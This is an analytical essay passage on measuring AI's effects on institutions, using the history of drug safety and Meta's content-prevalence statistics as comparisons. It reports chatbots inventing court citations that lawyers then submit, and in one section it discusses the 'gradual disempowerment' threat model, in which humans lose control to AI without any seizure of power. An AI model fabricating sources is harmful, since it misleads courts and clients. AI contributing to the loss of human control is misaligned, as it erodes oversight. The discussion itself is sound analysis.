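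Scientific papers show the same two effects, more volume and weaker signals. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, analysed papers that scientists had posted on three public servers, usually before peer review. On one server, scientists who appeared to have started using language models went on to post about a third more papers than similar scientists who had not. On the other two, they posted over 50% more. Polished prose would also now mislead an editor who used it as a rough guide to quality. Papers in more complex language were more likely to be published later in a journal or at a conference if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were written with it.

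Kusumegi and colleagues had to infer AI use from writing style, and productive scientists may have adopted AI sooner, so the increase in output is uncertain. Scientists whose first language isn't English gained the most, which is a real benefit because fluent English was never a fair measure of their science.

In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) argue that mathematics departments should stop treating papers alone as decisive evidence of ability, since a language model can now produce a decent result within an hour. They propose relying more on talks, discussion and oral examinations. This would probably work, and might even select better mathematicians, but it would take much longer. A committee can read 300 publication lists in a few days, while an hour's discussion with each of 300 candidates would take its members about two months of full-time work.

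### Invented citations in court

Court filings are an unusual case here because the best-known problem is false output. Chatbots sometimes cite court decisions that don't exist, and lawyers or people representing themselves submit the citations without checking. Because of these false citations, judges have to check the genuine ones too.

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) interviews Damien Charlotin, who keeps a database of rulings in cases where AI produced fake citations or other invented material. The barrister Matthew Lee tracks such cases in the United Kingdom. His count of confirmed or suspected cases rose from 76 on 3 September (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) to 100 by 28 October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*), an increase of almost a third in eight weeks. These dates reflect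 when Lee listed the cases, not when the documents were filed.

Meanwhile, the models have generally become more accurate. There is no contradiction, because the number of recorded cases is a product of several factors:

recorded cases = filings written with AI × chance that a filing contains an invented citation × chance that nobody removes it × chance that a court notices and records it

Suppose the second factor falls by 80%. If three times as many people use AI for their filings and nothing else changes, the number of rulings falls by 40%. But if people also check less carefully because the tool is usually right, so that twice as many of the invented citations survive, the number ends up 20% above its original level. If courts and opposing lawyers then become 50% better at spotting those citations, it ends up 80% above the original level. These figures are illustrative, but they show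 why one can't infer the hallucination rate from the number of rulings, or the reverse. The number of rulings could also fall without any improvement, for example if judges stop writing about a familiar problem.

AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes how judges have responded. Penalties may make lawyers more careful, but they do little to reduce the work of checking. Suppose that checking a citation takes five minutes, and that missing a false one creates ten hours of work for the court later. Checking is then worthwhile as long as more than about 0.8% of citations are false. If the share of false citations falls from 8% to 1%, the court still has to check every citation. The work of checking falls only when the share drops below the threshold, because the court then stops checking and lets the remaining false citations through.

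Error-free filings also take up court time. Someone who could never have afforded a lawyer can now submit a well-argued claim, and the court has to read it. If this makes the queues longer, part of the delay results from more people having access to the courts, a benefit that a measure of delay alone would leave out.

### Can institutions survive AI that works?

The law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) make a much broader argument in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, which covers the rule of law, universities and the free press. They say such institutions are valuable because people accept their roles and rules as legitimate, and because the institutions can change those rules when circumstances change. This depends on people who know their subject, argue with one another and answer for their decisions. Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI erodes expertise, cuts decision-making short and isolates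 people, which weakens the relationships through which institutions correct themselves. They conclude that current AI systems are likely to destroy these institutions. According to Stanford CIS's *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, they think this mostly happens when AI works exactly as its makers intended.

A young lawyer might take a question to a chatbot instead of a senior colleague. Even if the answer is correct and the client is served just as well, the colleague doesn't hear that the firm's standard contract confuses people, and the lawyer doesn't find out that two partners disagree about it. If this happens often enough, the firm gets worse at noticing its own problems, and the lawyer may also lose skill.

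I think the argument is persuasive up to the last step. Hartzog and Silbey give good reasons to expect AI to weaken some institutions, but AI would destroy those institutions only if they failed to adapt. Several of those described above have adapted within months. Employers turned to work histories, curl changed its rules for reports, and mathematicians are discussing oral examinations. Hartzog and Silbey could reply that AI erodes the ability to adapt, so later adjustments may be harder than the first ones. That is possible, but the evidence so far doesn't favour it.

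The effects of AI are also hard to separate from those of other causes. Public trust in institutions has fallen year after year, according to a review of the essay in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship. Much of that decline came before chatbots, so a further fall would not show that AI was responsible. An undated prediction that institutions will be destroyed is compatible with almost anything that happens in the next decade. A narrower claim would be easier to test, for example that newsrooms that adopt AI early become slower to correct mistakes than similar newsrooms that adopt it late.

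### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI seizing power. Its premise is that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. People can therefore pressure them by striking, leaving or refusing to cooperate, as well as by voting.

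AI then becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in more and more of these roles. A company or government that refuses to use it falls behind those that adopt it, so even leaders who dislike the trend have a reason to follow it. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to treat them well. For instance, a government that gets most of its revenue from taxing a few AI companies has less to fear from a general strike.

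Losses in one area then make losses in the others harder to resist. Companies that no longer depend on workers can use their wealth to influence the law, and AI-generated news and entertainment can influence what voters want. Every step may look sensible to the person who takes it, and every answer the models give along the way could pass a safety test.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the paper that he doubted this would happen if developers found a way, at little extra cost, to make each AI do what its designers intend. People could then ask faithful AI advisers where things were heading and have the advisers act to protect their interests. He was more worried that a small group would deliberately use AI to take power. But good advice may not be enough. A faithful adviser might correctly tell a company's director that replacing the staff is the company's best option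 given what its competitors are doing. Avoiding that outcome would require an agreement among the competitors, which AI might make easier to negotiate but no single adviser can provide.

People also may not lose power when nobody needs their labour. Pensioners in democracies do little paid work but have a lot of political influence because they vote. The comparison is imperfect, since pensioners live among workers whom the government does need and who expect to become pensioners. Oil states are a less comforting comparison, because many governments that live on oil revenue rather than taxes are not very responsive to their citizens. Some are responsive, including Norway's, but Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil.

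The early stages of gradual disempowerment would look much like ordinary automation that makes most people better off, so the theory is hard to test before it is too late to act on the result. Wages could fall as a share of national income in either case. A clearer sign would be governments becoming less responsive to voters as they depended less on taxes from wages, especially if this happened first in the countries that used AI most. The backlogs and weakened signals in mathematics, software and hiring support a more modest premise of the theory, that institutions can change in ways nobody chose while AI does what people ask of it, but they are not evidence that governments are becoming less responsive.

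## What did drug safety learn about harms that trials miss?

Drug regulators have dealt for more than sixty years with the gap between test results and real effects. Before a medicine goes on sale, its manufacturer gives it to volunteers and counts how many get better and how many fall ill. These trials are better evidence about harm than most tests of AI models, because they measure what happens to people. The closest equivalent of a hallucination rate would be the share of tablets in a batch that contain an impurity. Even so, regulators also detect and study harms from medicines after they go on sale, which is called pharmacovigilance.

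### Why approval trials miss harms

The last trials before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a new drug for sale usually include hundreds or thousands of patients, according to the National Academies' report *Pain Management and the Opioid Epidemic* (2017). By the rule of three, if none of 3,000 patients has a particular reaction, its true rate could still be 1 in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 cases among a million users.

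Trials are also short. About two-thirds of new drugs reach the market based on trials lasting six months or less, so a harm that takes a year to develop would not appear in them. Volunteers also often differ from the patients who later take the drug. The main trial of one long-acting form of the opioid hydrocodone included only people with lower back pain, although people with cancer or arthritis might also receive the drug. *Texting-Based Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions to Ensure Patient Safety* adds that many reactions involving a second drug or another illness are discovered only in ordinary use.

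Even the harms that trials detect may not reach readers. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites an assessment of six leading medical journals in which 27.1% of articles about trials gave no information on severe adverse events.

Longer trials with more varied patients would find more harms, but they would also keep useful drugs from people who need them. Regulators therefore approve drugs without knowing all their harms and try to learn more afterwards.

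### Thalidomide and the start of systematic reporting

Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, went on sale in Germany in the late 1950s and spread to more than 50 countries. FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey withheld US approval because the safety data were insufficient. *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* reports that the drug caused birth defects in about 12,000 infants, 40% of whom died.

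In 1961 an Australian obstetrician, William McBride, suggested a link between thalidomide and birth defects in a letter to *The Lancet*. According to *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance*, he had observed malformations in up to 20% of babies whose mothers took the drug, compared with the usual 1.5%. In 50 births, that would mean up to ten cases instead of about one. Many of the affected babies had a limb defect so rare that few doctors had ever seen it. An attentive doctor could notice an effect this large and unusual without statistics.

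Governments then set up systems to collect such observations. The World Health Organization started an international monitoring programme in 1968, which now has more than 150 member countries, and the United States introduced its MedWatch programme in 1993, according to *Adverse drug reaction reporting and monitoring*. American manufacturers must pass on reports of serious and unexpected reactions within 15 days. Doctors and patients can also report reactions, but they don't have to and rarely do.

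Analysts search these reports for drugs that appear unusually often with a particular illness. One common measure, which the British regulator uses, is the proportional reporting ratio. Suppose the reports for a new drug and for all other drugs look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| New drug | a = 20 | b = 980 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 199,000 |

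The ratio compares the share of liver failure in the two rows:

[a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = (20/1,000) / (1,000/200,000) = 2% / 0.5% = 4

Liver failure's share of reports is therefore four times as large for the new drug as for the others. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* counts a result as a signal if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and two statistical checks indicate that the result is unlikely to be due to chance. The example easily meets these criteria, with a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of about 2.6 to 6.2.

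A signal is only a reason to investigate, because the ratio compares reports, not patients. If the drug also prompted 4,000 reports of nausea, liver failure's share of the drug's reports would drop to 20 in 5,000, and the ratio from 4 to 0.8. The signal would disappear even though the same number of patients had liver failure.

### Reports without a denominator

Most adverse drug reactions go unreported. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries in which the median under-reporting rate was 94%. Even severe reactions can go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis causes large areas of skin to die and peel away, yet *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 episodes reached the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, by contrast, reports were filed for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe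 skin reactions.

Because reporting rates vary so much, multiplying the number of reports by a fixed number can't correct for under-reporting. Twenty reports would mean about 330 cases at a 6% reporting rate, 500 at the Canadian rate and 28 at the Australian rate.

The reports also don't include the people who took the drug and stayed well. *A real-world disproportionality analysis of cyclosporine* points out that the number of people exposed is hard to estimate. Without that number, analysts can't calculate incidence, the share of users who have the reaction. AI incident databases have the same weakness.

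Trends are ambiguous for similar reasons. Serious drug reactions reported to the FDA rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times as fast as outpatient prescriptions. Drugs may have become more dangerous, but doctors may also have become more willing to report reactions. The number of court rulings on invented citations similarly depends on how often judges notice them.

Active surveillance avoids part of this problem by starting with the people who took a drug, whether or not anyone suspects a reaction. The FDA's Sentinel System, which grew out of a 2008 pilot programme, lets the agency study electronic health care data through a network run by an independent contractor. Analysts can count the people who received a drug, see how many later had a heart attack and compare them with people who took something else. But they can find only what doctors put in the records, and people who take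 a drug usually differ from people who don't. In 2017 the National Academies committee thought Sentinel was promising but judged that it had not yet led to rapid safety assessments.

### Rofecoxib and a harm that no doctor could notice

Merck sold rofecoxib under the name Vioxx as a painkiller that was easier on the gut than older drugs such as naproxen. In a trial called VIGOR, Claire Bombardier and colleagues randomly gave one of the two drugs to 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis and followed them for a median of nine months. They reported the results in *Comparison of upper gastrointestinal toxicity of rofecoxib and naproxen* (2000). The heart attack rates below come from the fuller counts that emerged later:

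| Events per 100 patient-years | Rofecoxib | Naproxen |
|---|---|---|
| Ulcers, bleeding and other gut events | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| Complicated gut events only | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Heart attacks (computed) | 0.74 | 0.15 |

Merck designed rofecoxib to cause fewer gut problems, and in a trial it did. For every 100 patients who took it for a year instead of naproxen, there were 0.8 fewer complicated gut events but 0.6 more heart attacks. The trial's main result was correct, and it was relevant because gut events are a real harm rather than a surrogate endpoint, but it was a poor guide to whether the drug was safe overall.

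The article presented the difference in heart attacks as a lower risk with naproxen. Because the trial had no placebo group, its data could not show whether naproxen protected the heart or rofecoxib damaged it. The journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), later wrote in *Expression of Concern* that the article had left out three heart attacks, all in the rofecoxib group, although at least two of its authors knew about them four and a half months before publication. Merck replied that they occurred after the cut-off date for the analysis. Including them brings the count to 20 heart attacks against 4, and raises the relative risk from 4.25 to 5 (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 20). That change is modest compared with the uncertainty, but the omission also made the risk look confined to patients who already needed aspirin for their hearts.

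The decisive evidence of rofecoxib's cardiovascular risk came from APPROVe, a three-year trial of whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports that confirmed heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events affected 46 of the 1,287 people on rofecoxib and 26 of the 1,299 on a placebo, or 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years. Because the comparison was with a placebo, a protective effect of naproxen could not explain the difference. Ten people died in each group. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after more than five years on sale.

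A doctor with 100 patients on rofecoxib would have seen between one and two such events a year instead of about one. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so an extra one would not have looked odd. Reports from doctors, which work well for finding a harm like thalidomide's, are therefore a poor way to find a small increase in a common disease.

The APPROVe article also stated that the risk became apparent only after 18 months. Merck, which faced thousands of lawsuits, used this claim in court to argue that shorter use was safe, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Medical Journal Issues Vioxx Study Correction* (2006). The journal then corrected the article because of an error in the statistical test. Its statistical consultant said the data could not show that a shorter course was safe, NEJM Clinician (2006) reports. In the final analysis, *Cardiovascular events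 associated with rofecoxib* (2008), the risk did not change substantially over time, and the results were compatible with an early increase. Inferring that shorter use was safe resembles treating a test with no failures as proof that the failure rate is zero. Few events had occurred in the first 18 months, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

Researchers at the FDA and Kaiser Permanente, a large health care organisation, looked for the same harm in ordinary use. They followed 1.4 million Californians who had taken rofecoxib or related painkillers and found 8,143 cases of serious heart disease. After adjustment for other risks, the odds were 1.59 times as high for people taking rofecoxib as for those taking celecoxib, its main competitor (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.32). To estimate the effect on the whole country, they used in essence this calculation:

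excess cases = years of use × background rate × (relative risk − 1)

Americans had filled about 107 million prescriptions for rofecoxib, 17.6% of them for high doses. The researchers took relative risks of 5 for high doses and 2 for standard doses from Merck's own trials, and a background rate of 7.9 to 12.4 heart attacks per 1,000 people a year from other studies. From these figures, they estimated 88,000 to 140,000 excess cases of serious heart disease.

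The estimate depends heavily on those relative risks. The Californian records give lower figures, 3.00 for high doses and 1.23 for standard doses, when the comparison is with people who had stopped taking such painkillers. The standard-dose figure is compatible with no increase in risk. Using these figures instead would cut the national estimate to roughly 31,000 to 50,000, which is still a large number for a harm that individual doctors had little chance of noticing.

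Rofecoxib is in one way a good case for simple rates, because its total harm is the sum of the harms to individual patients. Researchers only had to measure the right outcome in enough people against a suitable comparison, which would not have been enough for opioids or antibiotics.

### Opioids and a rate from the wrong patients

In 1980 Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They had looked at 39,946 hospital patients, according to Becker's editorial in the *BMJ*. *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective* reports that they found four cases of addiction among the 11,882 patients who received opioids, or about 1 in 3,000.

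The number may have been roughly right for those patients. But their hospital stays were brief, as NPR Illinois (2017) notes, and nurses controlled the doses. Someone with chronic back pain may take opioids at home for years. Records of short hospital stays can't show whether that person will become addicted.

Other people nevertheless used the letter as evidence about long-term treatment. Leung and colleagues found 608 citations of it up to March 2017. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* reports their findings that 72% of the citing works used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare, and that 81% didn't mention that the patients were in hospital. Citations more than doubled in 1996, the year OxyContin, a long-acting form of the opioid oxycodone, entered the market. Its manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, relied partly on the letter to claim that fewer than 1%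 of pain patients became addicted.

If an addiction rate of 1 in 3,000 had held for, say, ten million people with chronic pain, about 3,300 would have become addicted. By 2017 millions of Americans were addicted to opioids, and overdoses of prescription opioids had killed more than 183,000 people since 1999.

A count of citations can't show how many prescriptions the letter caused. Purdue also marketed OxyContin heavily, and annual sales rose from $48 million to more than $1 billion. The National Academies report describes an experiment in which doctors watched videos of actors playing patients with sciatica symptoms. When the actor asked for oxycodone, 19.8% of the doctors said they would prescribe it, compared with 1% when the actor made no specific request. Advertising that leads patients to ask for a drug could therefore have mattered more than anything doctors had read. Leung and colleagues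 claim only that the citations contributed to the crisis by easing doctors' worries about addiction.

Even an accurate addiction rate for long-term patients would have left out much of the harm, because lawfully dispensed pills often reach other people. A relative may take them from a bathroom cabinet, or a patient may sell them. In one survey, about three-quarters of people who had used heroin in the past year had misused prescription opioids first. Some of them may never have had a prescription, and no trial of patients, however long, would have included those people.

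### Antibiotics and a harm that trials cancel out

Resistance to antibiotics is a spillover that ordinary trials can't detect. Each course kills susceptible bacteria and gives resistant ones more room to spread. Suppose one course spares a patient two days of illness, but through resistance costs each of 100,000 other people an average of three seconds of illness. Those seconds add up to about three and a half days, so the course does more harm than good, although nobody could notice the harm in any one person. (The numbers are invented.)

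An ordinary randomised trial would detect the benefit of two days but miss the harm of three and a half. Patients who get the antibiotic and patients who get a placebo live in the same towns and are exposed to the same bacteria, so resistance affects both groups equally and the comparison doesn't show it. A larger trial of the same kind would measure the benefit more precisely but still miss the harm. To detect it, researchers would have to compare whole communities that use different amounts of antibiotics.

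Regulators found this kind of harm hard to act on. Scientists had recognised resistance as a problem by the late 1960s, and farmers were giving animals antibiotics to make them grow faster as well as to treat disease. In 1977 the FDA announced plans to withdraw approval for some of these uses of penicillin and tetracycline, but for decades it struggled to provide conclusive evidence that these uses endangered people. From 2003, manufacturers of new antimicrobial drugs for animals had to show a reasonable certainty that the use would not harm human health, so uncertainty now counted against approval.

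The FDA required antibiotic labels to urge doctors to prescribe the drugs only when they strongly suspect a bacterial infection. This warning may prevent useless prescriptions, but it does less to limit useful ones, because the patient still benefits while most of the harm from antibiotic resistance falls on other people.

### Counting households and society

The National Academies committee advised the FDA to consider such effects in every decision about opioids. Besides pain relief and addiction among patients, the agency would weigh the effects on patients' households, crime, unemployment, the illegal market, and people who might move from pills to heroin. The committee wanted trials to collect reports from family members because patients may hide their misuse. It also suggested measuring these effects on a common scale, such as quality-adjusted life years.

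Counting effects beyond a drug's own users can make a dangerous drug look better as well as worse. In one of the committee's examples, a new opioid is expected to cause 500 overdose deaths a year but to prevent 5,000 deaths from other opioids by replacing them. Approving it would save a net 4,500 lives a year, even though it would look deadly if judged only by what happens to its users.

The FDA had already dealt with a drug that harmed people who weren't taking it. In 2009 it learned that children were suffering serious side effects after touching the skin of adults who used testosterone gel. It demanded a prominent warning and a safety plan, the first designed solely to protect someone other than the patient.

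FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb welcomed the committee's report and said the agency had recently adopted many of its recommendations, according to AJMC. In June 2017, a month before the report came out, the FDA had asked the manufacturer of the opioid Opana ER to take it off the market. The company had reformulated the tablets to make them harder to misuse, but the FDA was concerned that the change had led more people to inject the drug, causing outbreaks of HIV and hepatitis C. In 2019 the FDA proposed in draft guidance to consider risks to people other than the patient when reviewing opioids.

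Opana ER shows why a regulator might want to consider a drug's effects on people other than patients, but also how hard it is to predict what people will do. A forecast of 5,000 prevented deaths requires knowing which drugs users would switch to, and the data on illegal markets are poor. The committee conceded this, but argued that a regulator shouldn't leave out an important effect because it is hard to quantify. That seems right, since leaving an effect out treats it as zero. Including uncertain effects does give the regulator more discretion, though, and a company whose drug the FDA rejects on uncertain social grounds would have some reason to complain.

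Patients in pain have a stronger complaint. If the FDA refuses a drug because other people might misuse it, patients who would have used it properly go without. When the government tightened the rules on common hydrocodone products in 2014, doctors prescribed much less of them, but three years later nobody yet knew whether health had improved. Untreated pain counts as a harm in the committee's framework, but that doesn't settle how much of one person's pain is worth accepting to prevent another person's addiction.

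### How well the comparison with AI holds

Thalidomide, rofecoxib and opioids are famous because of the harm they caused. The committee thought that the FDA's usual approach of judging each drug on its own data works well in most cases. So the history of medicine shows that pre-release results can be badly misleading about some kinds of harm, but not that they usually are.

The comparison with AI is also weaker because AI use has no good equivalent of a dose. In the Californian records, the odds of heart disease were 1.47 times as high with standard doses of rofecoxib as with celecoxib, and 3.58 times as high with larger doses. An increase with dose makes a causal explanation more believable, although the second figure is based on only 18 people taking the larger doses. Even then, the researchers had to check prescription records by hand to work out the doses, because some patients took half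 a tablet and others took two. Time spent with a chatbot is a much rougher measure of exposure. An hour of debugging and an hour of discussing a supposed conspiracy are the same amount of use, but there is little reason to expect them to have the same effect.

Doctors also record the outcomes of drugs in standard codes. The researchers in California could find heart attacks by searching for a code, and laboratory tests confirmed 87% of those that led to a hospital stay. Hospitals have no code for some harms that AI might cause, such as losing the ability to write a legal argument. Opioid addiction is an intermediate case, since it has codes but doctors often fail to record it because of the stigma.

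A third difference is that a drug stays the same. A rofecoxib tablet from 2004 was the same product as one from 1999, so doctors could learn something about their next prescription from a three-year trial. Developers replace or update AI models far more often, so the model tested in the Turkish trial of AI tutors is already old.

Finally, researchers can usually find people who haven't taken a drug, but it is difficult to find people unaffected by an AI tool once it is part of a school or a labour market. Even if a student never opens the AI tutor, their teacher may have changed the course because of it. Antibiotics raise the same problem, and decades of drug trials have not solved it.

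Some AI tools are easier than others to study the way we study drugs. Colonoscopy tools have a narrow purpose and an outcome that hospitals already count, and doctors still do many procedures without them, so researchers could look for a loss of skill among the Polish doctors. It is much harder to study the effects of a general chatbot this way.

AI developers have one advantage over drug regulators, because their servers record almost exactly how many conversations people have with a model and, in many cases, what they ask. The FDA often has to guess how many people took a drug before it can interpret the reports of harm. But developers mostly lack information about what happened to people after the conversations.

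## What did social media companies' safety figures leave out?

Social media companies faced the same gap in their data before AI developers did. Since 2018, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published estimates of how much rule-breaking content people see on those platforms. It also privately surveyed users about bad experiences, and lawsuits have made some of the results public. Outsiders can therefore compare what the company published with what it knew, which is rarely possible.

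### How Meta measures prevalence

Meta's main published measure is prevalence:

prevalence = views of rule-breaking content / all views of content

Meta estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules by having people check a sample of views. According to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting*, at least two reviewers label every sample, and a third decides if they disagree. The samples come from the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views. When violations are very rare, Meta gives only an upper limit, such as "at most 0.05%".

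Prevalence measures how often people view content that breaks the rules. This makes more sense than counting posts because, as Meta explains, people may see a post a million times or not at all. In the last quarter of 2021, Meta took action against 6.6 million pieces of bullying content on Instagram, but that number could rise either because there was more bullying or because the filters had improved. Prevalence also includes the content that the filters miss, which is why Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice president of integrity, called it the most important measure, WABE reported.

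Facebook (2019) compared prevalence, the percentage of views that are of harmful content, to the concentration of a pollutant such as nitrogen dioxide in the air. The comparison explains the sampling well, but a pollution reading is useful partly because people on the same street breathe similar air in similar amounts. On Instagram, each user has a different feed, and someone who spends four hours a day there sees many times more posts than someone who spends five minutes. If all users doubled their time on the app, they would see twice as much bullying, but its prevalence would stay the same.

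Regulators also have decades of medical research on how much nitrogen dioxide makes people ill. The US annual limit is 53 parts per billion, or 0.0000053%, so even a tiny percentage can be too high. Nobody has comparable evidence on how bullying in 0.05% of views affects a fourteen-year-old.

Facebook recognised this gap early on. Schultz (2018), in *Hard Questions*, an article by the company's head of data analytics, gives a formula for the harm it wanted to reduce:

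total impact = views of violating content × impact per view

Schultz writes that views are relatively easy to count, but that the company can't numerically compare the impact of, say, hate speech and graphic violence. Instead, it ranks the kinds of harm by priority, which Schultz admits is partly subjective. Prevalence uses only the number of views from this formula, divided by all views. The formula also assumes that harm adds up from one view to the next.

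Prevalence, like the rates for AI models, depends on who labels the content. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the reported prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in one quarter. Meta attributes the apparent rise to better training for reviewers and changes in how they work. Meta was also starting to use AI to help measure prevalence, which could shift the figures again.

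Events outside the company also affect these figures. Violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16% of views in late 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, an increase of about a third. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes the rise to "real world events", so it doesn't necessarily mean that moderation got worse.

### Two percentages for the same behaviour

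In October 2023, 33 states sued Meta in a federal court in California. In their complaint, they compared Meta's prevalence figures with the results of two internal surveys. In the Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey (TRIPS), Meta asked users whether they had encountered various kinds of rule-breaking behaviour. In the summer of 2021, it asked Instagram users about a wider range of problems in a survey named after its Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF).

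Meta estimated that 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views were of hate speech, but 19.3% of Instagram users and 17.6% of Facebook users said in the TRIPS survey that they had witnessed hate speech or discrimination, according to Social Media Today. The BEEF figures for Instagram are similar. Those below come from the complaint and from *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids* by CCDH, a campaign group that obtained a copy of the survey. The prevalence figures are for the last quarter of 2021.

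| Instagram, 2021 | Share of views (prevalence) | Share of users who saw it within seven days (BEEF) | Weekly views at which the two would agree (computed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullying | 0.05–0.06% | 28.3% | about 550–670 |
| Hate | 0.02–0.03% | 25.3% | about 970–1,460 |
| Self-harm | at most 0.05% | 6.7% | at least 140 |

The states alleged that Meta misled the public by publishing the low figures and leaving out the high ones. Tennessee alleged in a separate complaint that the reports give the false impression that people rarely encounter harmful content on the platform.

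The figures can nevertheless all be true, because one column is a share of views and the other a share of users. The last column applies the formula for the chance of at least one event. If 0.05% of views are of bullying, independently of each other, someone who sees 665 posts in a week has a chance of

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^665 ≈ 28%

of seeing at least one that is. That is only 95 posts a day. Self-harm fits even more easily. For 6.7% of people with 665 views to see it, about 1 view in 9,600 would have to show it, or roughly 0.01%, which is well below Meta's upper limit.

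Many users probably see far more than 665 posts a week. If bullying were spread evenly across feeds, 78% of people who see 3,000 posts a week would encounter it, well above the 28.3% who reported it. Rule-breaking posts may be concentrated in certain people's feeds, or users may scroll past some without noticing. Either way, the difference between 0.05% and 28.3% isn't evidence that Meta miscounted.

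An engineer who wants to know whether a new filter works can reasonably use prevalence, the share of views that contain bullying. But that figure alone can easily mislead a parent deciding whether to let a child use Instagram. The parent wants to know how likely the child is to encounter bullying, which also depends on how many posts the child will see and how unevenly the bullying is spread.

### Harms that break no rule

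The surveys also counted things that Meta's rules allow. Instagram ran BEEF partly because TRIPS concentrated on policy violations, but people have bad experiences for other reasons too, according to internal slides that became a court exhibit (Instagram, 2024). BEEF's question about bullying included insulting or disrespecting someone and leaving someone out. A teenager who sees photographs of a party that a friend wasn't invited to might truthfully answer yes, although no reviewer would label the photographs a violation.

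So the 28.3% reflects both the change of denominator and the broader definition, and we can't tell from the published numbers how much each contributes. Meta was in a better position to find out, because the survey team planned to combine people's answers with logs of their activity, including how many posts they had viewed in the past week. The company could have used those logs, together with labelled samples of what respondents had seen, to estimate how many of them had encountered bullying that broke its rules.

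Prevalence figures miss some harms simply because they count only posts that break the rules. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys said that other people's posts had made them feel worse about themselves in the past week. A flattering holiday photograph can have this effect, but it breaks no rule, so even an accurate prevalence figure would leave it out, however many people it upset.

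Unwanted sexual advances can break Meta's rules, but its report for late 2021 has no prevalence figure for them. Of the people who had received one in the past week, 68.6% said it happened in a private message. Even if Meta had sampled such messages, they would hardly have affected a measure based on views. A message to one person may get a single view, and that view would count the same as a view of a rude joke, even if the message frightened a teenager.

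Unlike prevalence, BEEF had a comparison group. The researchers surveyed ordinary users and a "holdout" group from whom Instagram had withheld six months of changes by the teams working on these problems. Users who received the changes were less likely to report seeing violent or disturbing images that bothered them or having difficulty posting, but more likely to report concerns about privacy. The researchers found no other statistically significant differences between the groups, although they had chosen the sample size to detect a difference of one percentage point. Six months is a short time, but the comparison directly tested whether the changes had improved people's experience.

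### Bejar's warning and Meta's defence

Arturo Bejar ran the engineering and product group responsible for user safety at Facebook from 2009 to 2015, and returned in 2019 for two years as a consultant to Instagram. On 5 October 2021, he emailed Mark Zuckerberg and other senior leaders about the gap between what the company reported and what users experienced. Bejar (2023), in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, told a US Senate subcommittee that Zuckerberg never replied. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, asked for a meeting.

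According to the email, 51% of users had a bad experience on Instagram each week, 1% of those reported it, and 2% of those who reported it got the content taken down. So about 1 in 5,000 people with a bad experience got the content removed. A company that relied on users' reports would miss 99% of the people with a bad experience, which is worse than the median under-reporting rate of 94% for adverse drug reactions.

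Stricter enforcement wouldn't have closed the gap either. Bejar testified that by 2015 Facebook knew well over 90% of the problems people reported did not technically break its rules. Half of the cases that teenagers described as their most intense bad experiences involved content that looked harmless to outsiders. Someone who labels a post without knowing who will read it can't see such harm, as with the chatbot's advice to a patient with delusions.

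Bejar's 51% is close to the 51.6% in the BEEF slides, which is the share of respondents who had at least one of five problems in the past week. The researchers drew the five at random from a list of 22, which included too many advertisements, a crashing app and too few people seeing one's posts, so 51% is not the share of users whom Instagram harmed. The share who had at least one of the 22 problems was probably higher than 51.6%, because anyone asked about all of them would have had more chances to say yes.

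The email also gave rates for 13- to 15-year-olds, of whom 21.8% had been bullied within a week and 24.4% had received unwanted sexual advances. Instagram's researchers later revised the second figure to 13%, as Bejar acknowledged. The slides put bullying at 14.4% of boys and 8.6% of girls in that age group, also well below the email's figure, but they leave out teenagers whose gender Meta had not recorded. Only about two-thirds of respondents completed the survey. These figures could easily be wrong by several points, which is a large error for a rate of 13% but not enough to bring it close to 0.05%.

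Meta's spokesman Andy Stone responded to the states' lawsuit by saying, correctly, that prevalence and surveys of users' perceptions measure different things, and that the company acts on both. Both measures also depend on judgment. Survey respondents may disagree about whether a remark is an insult or a joke. Prevalence depends on the judgments Meta's staff make when they write the rules and reviewers make when they apply them to a post.

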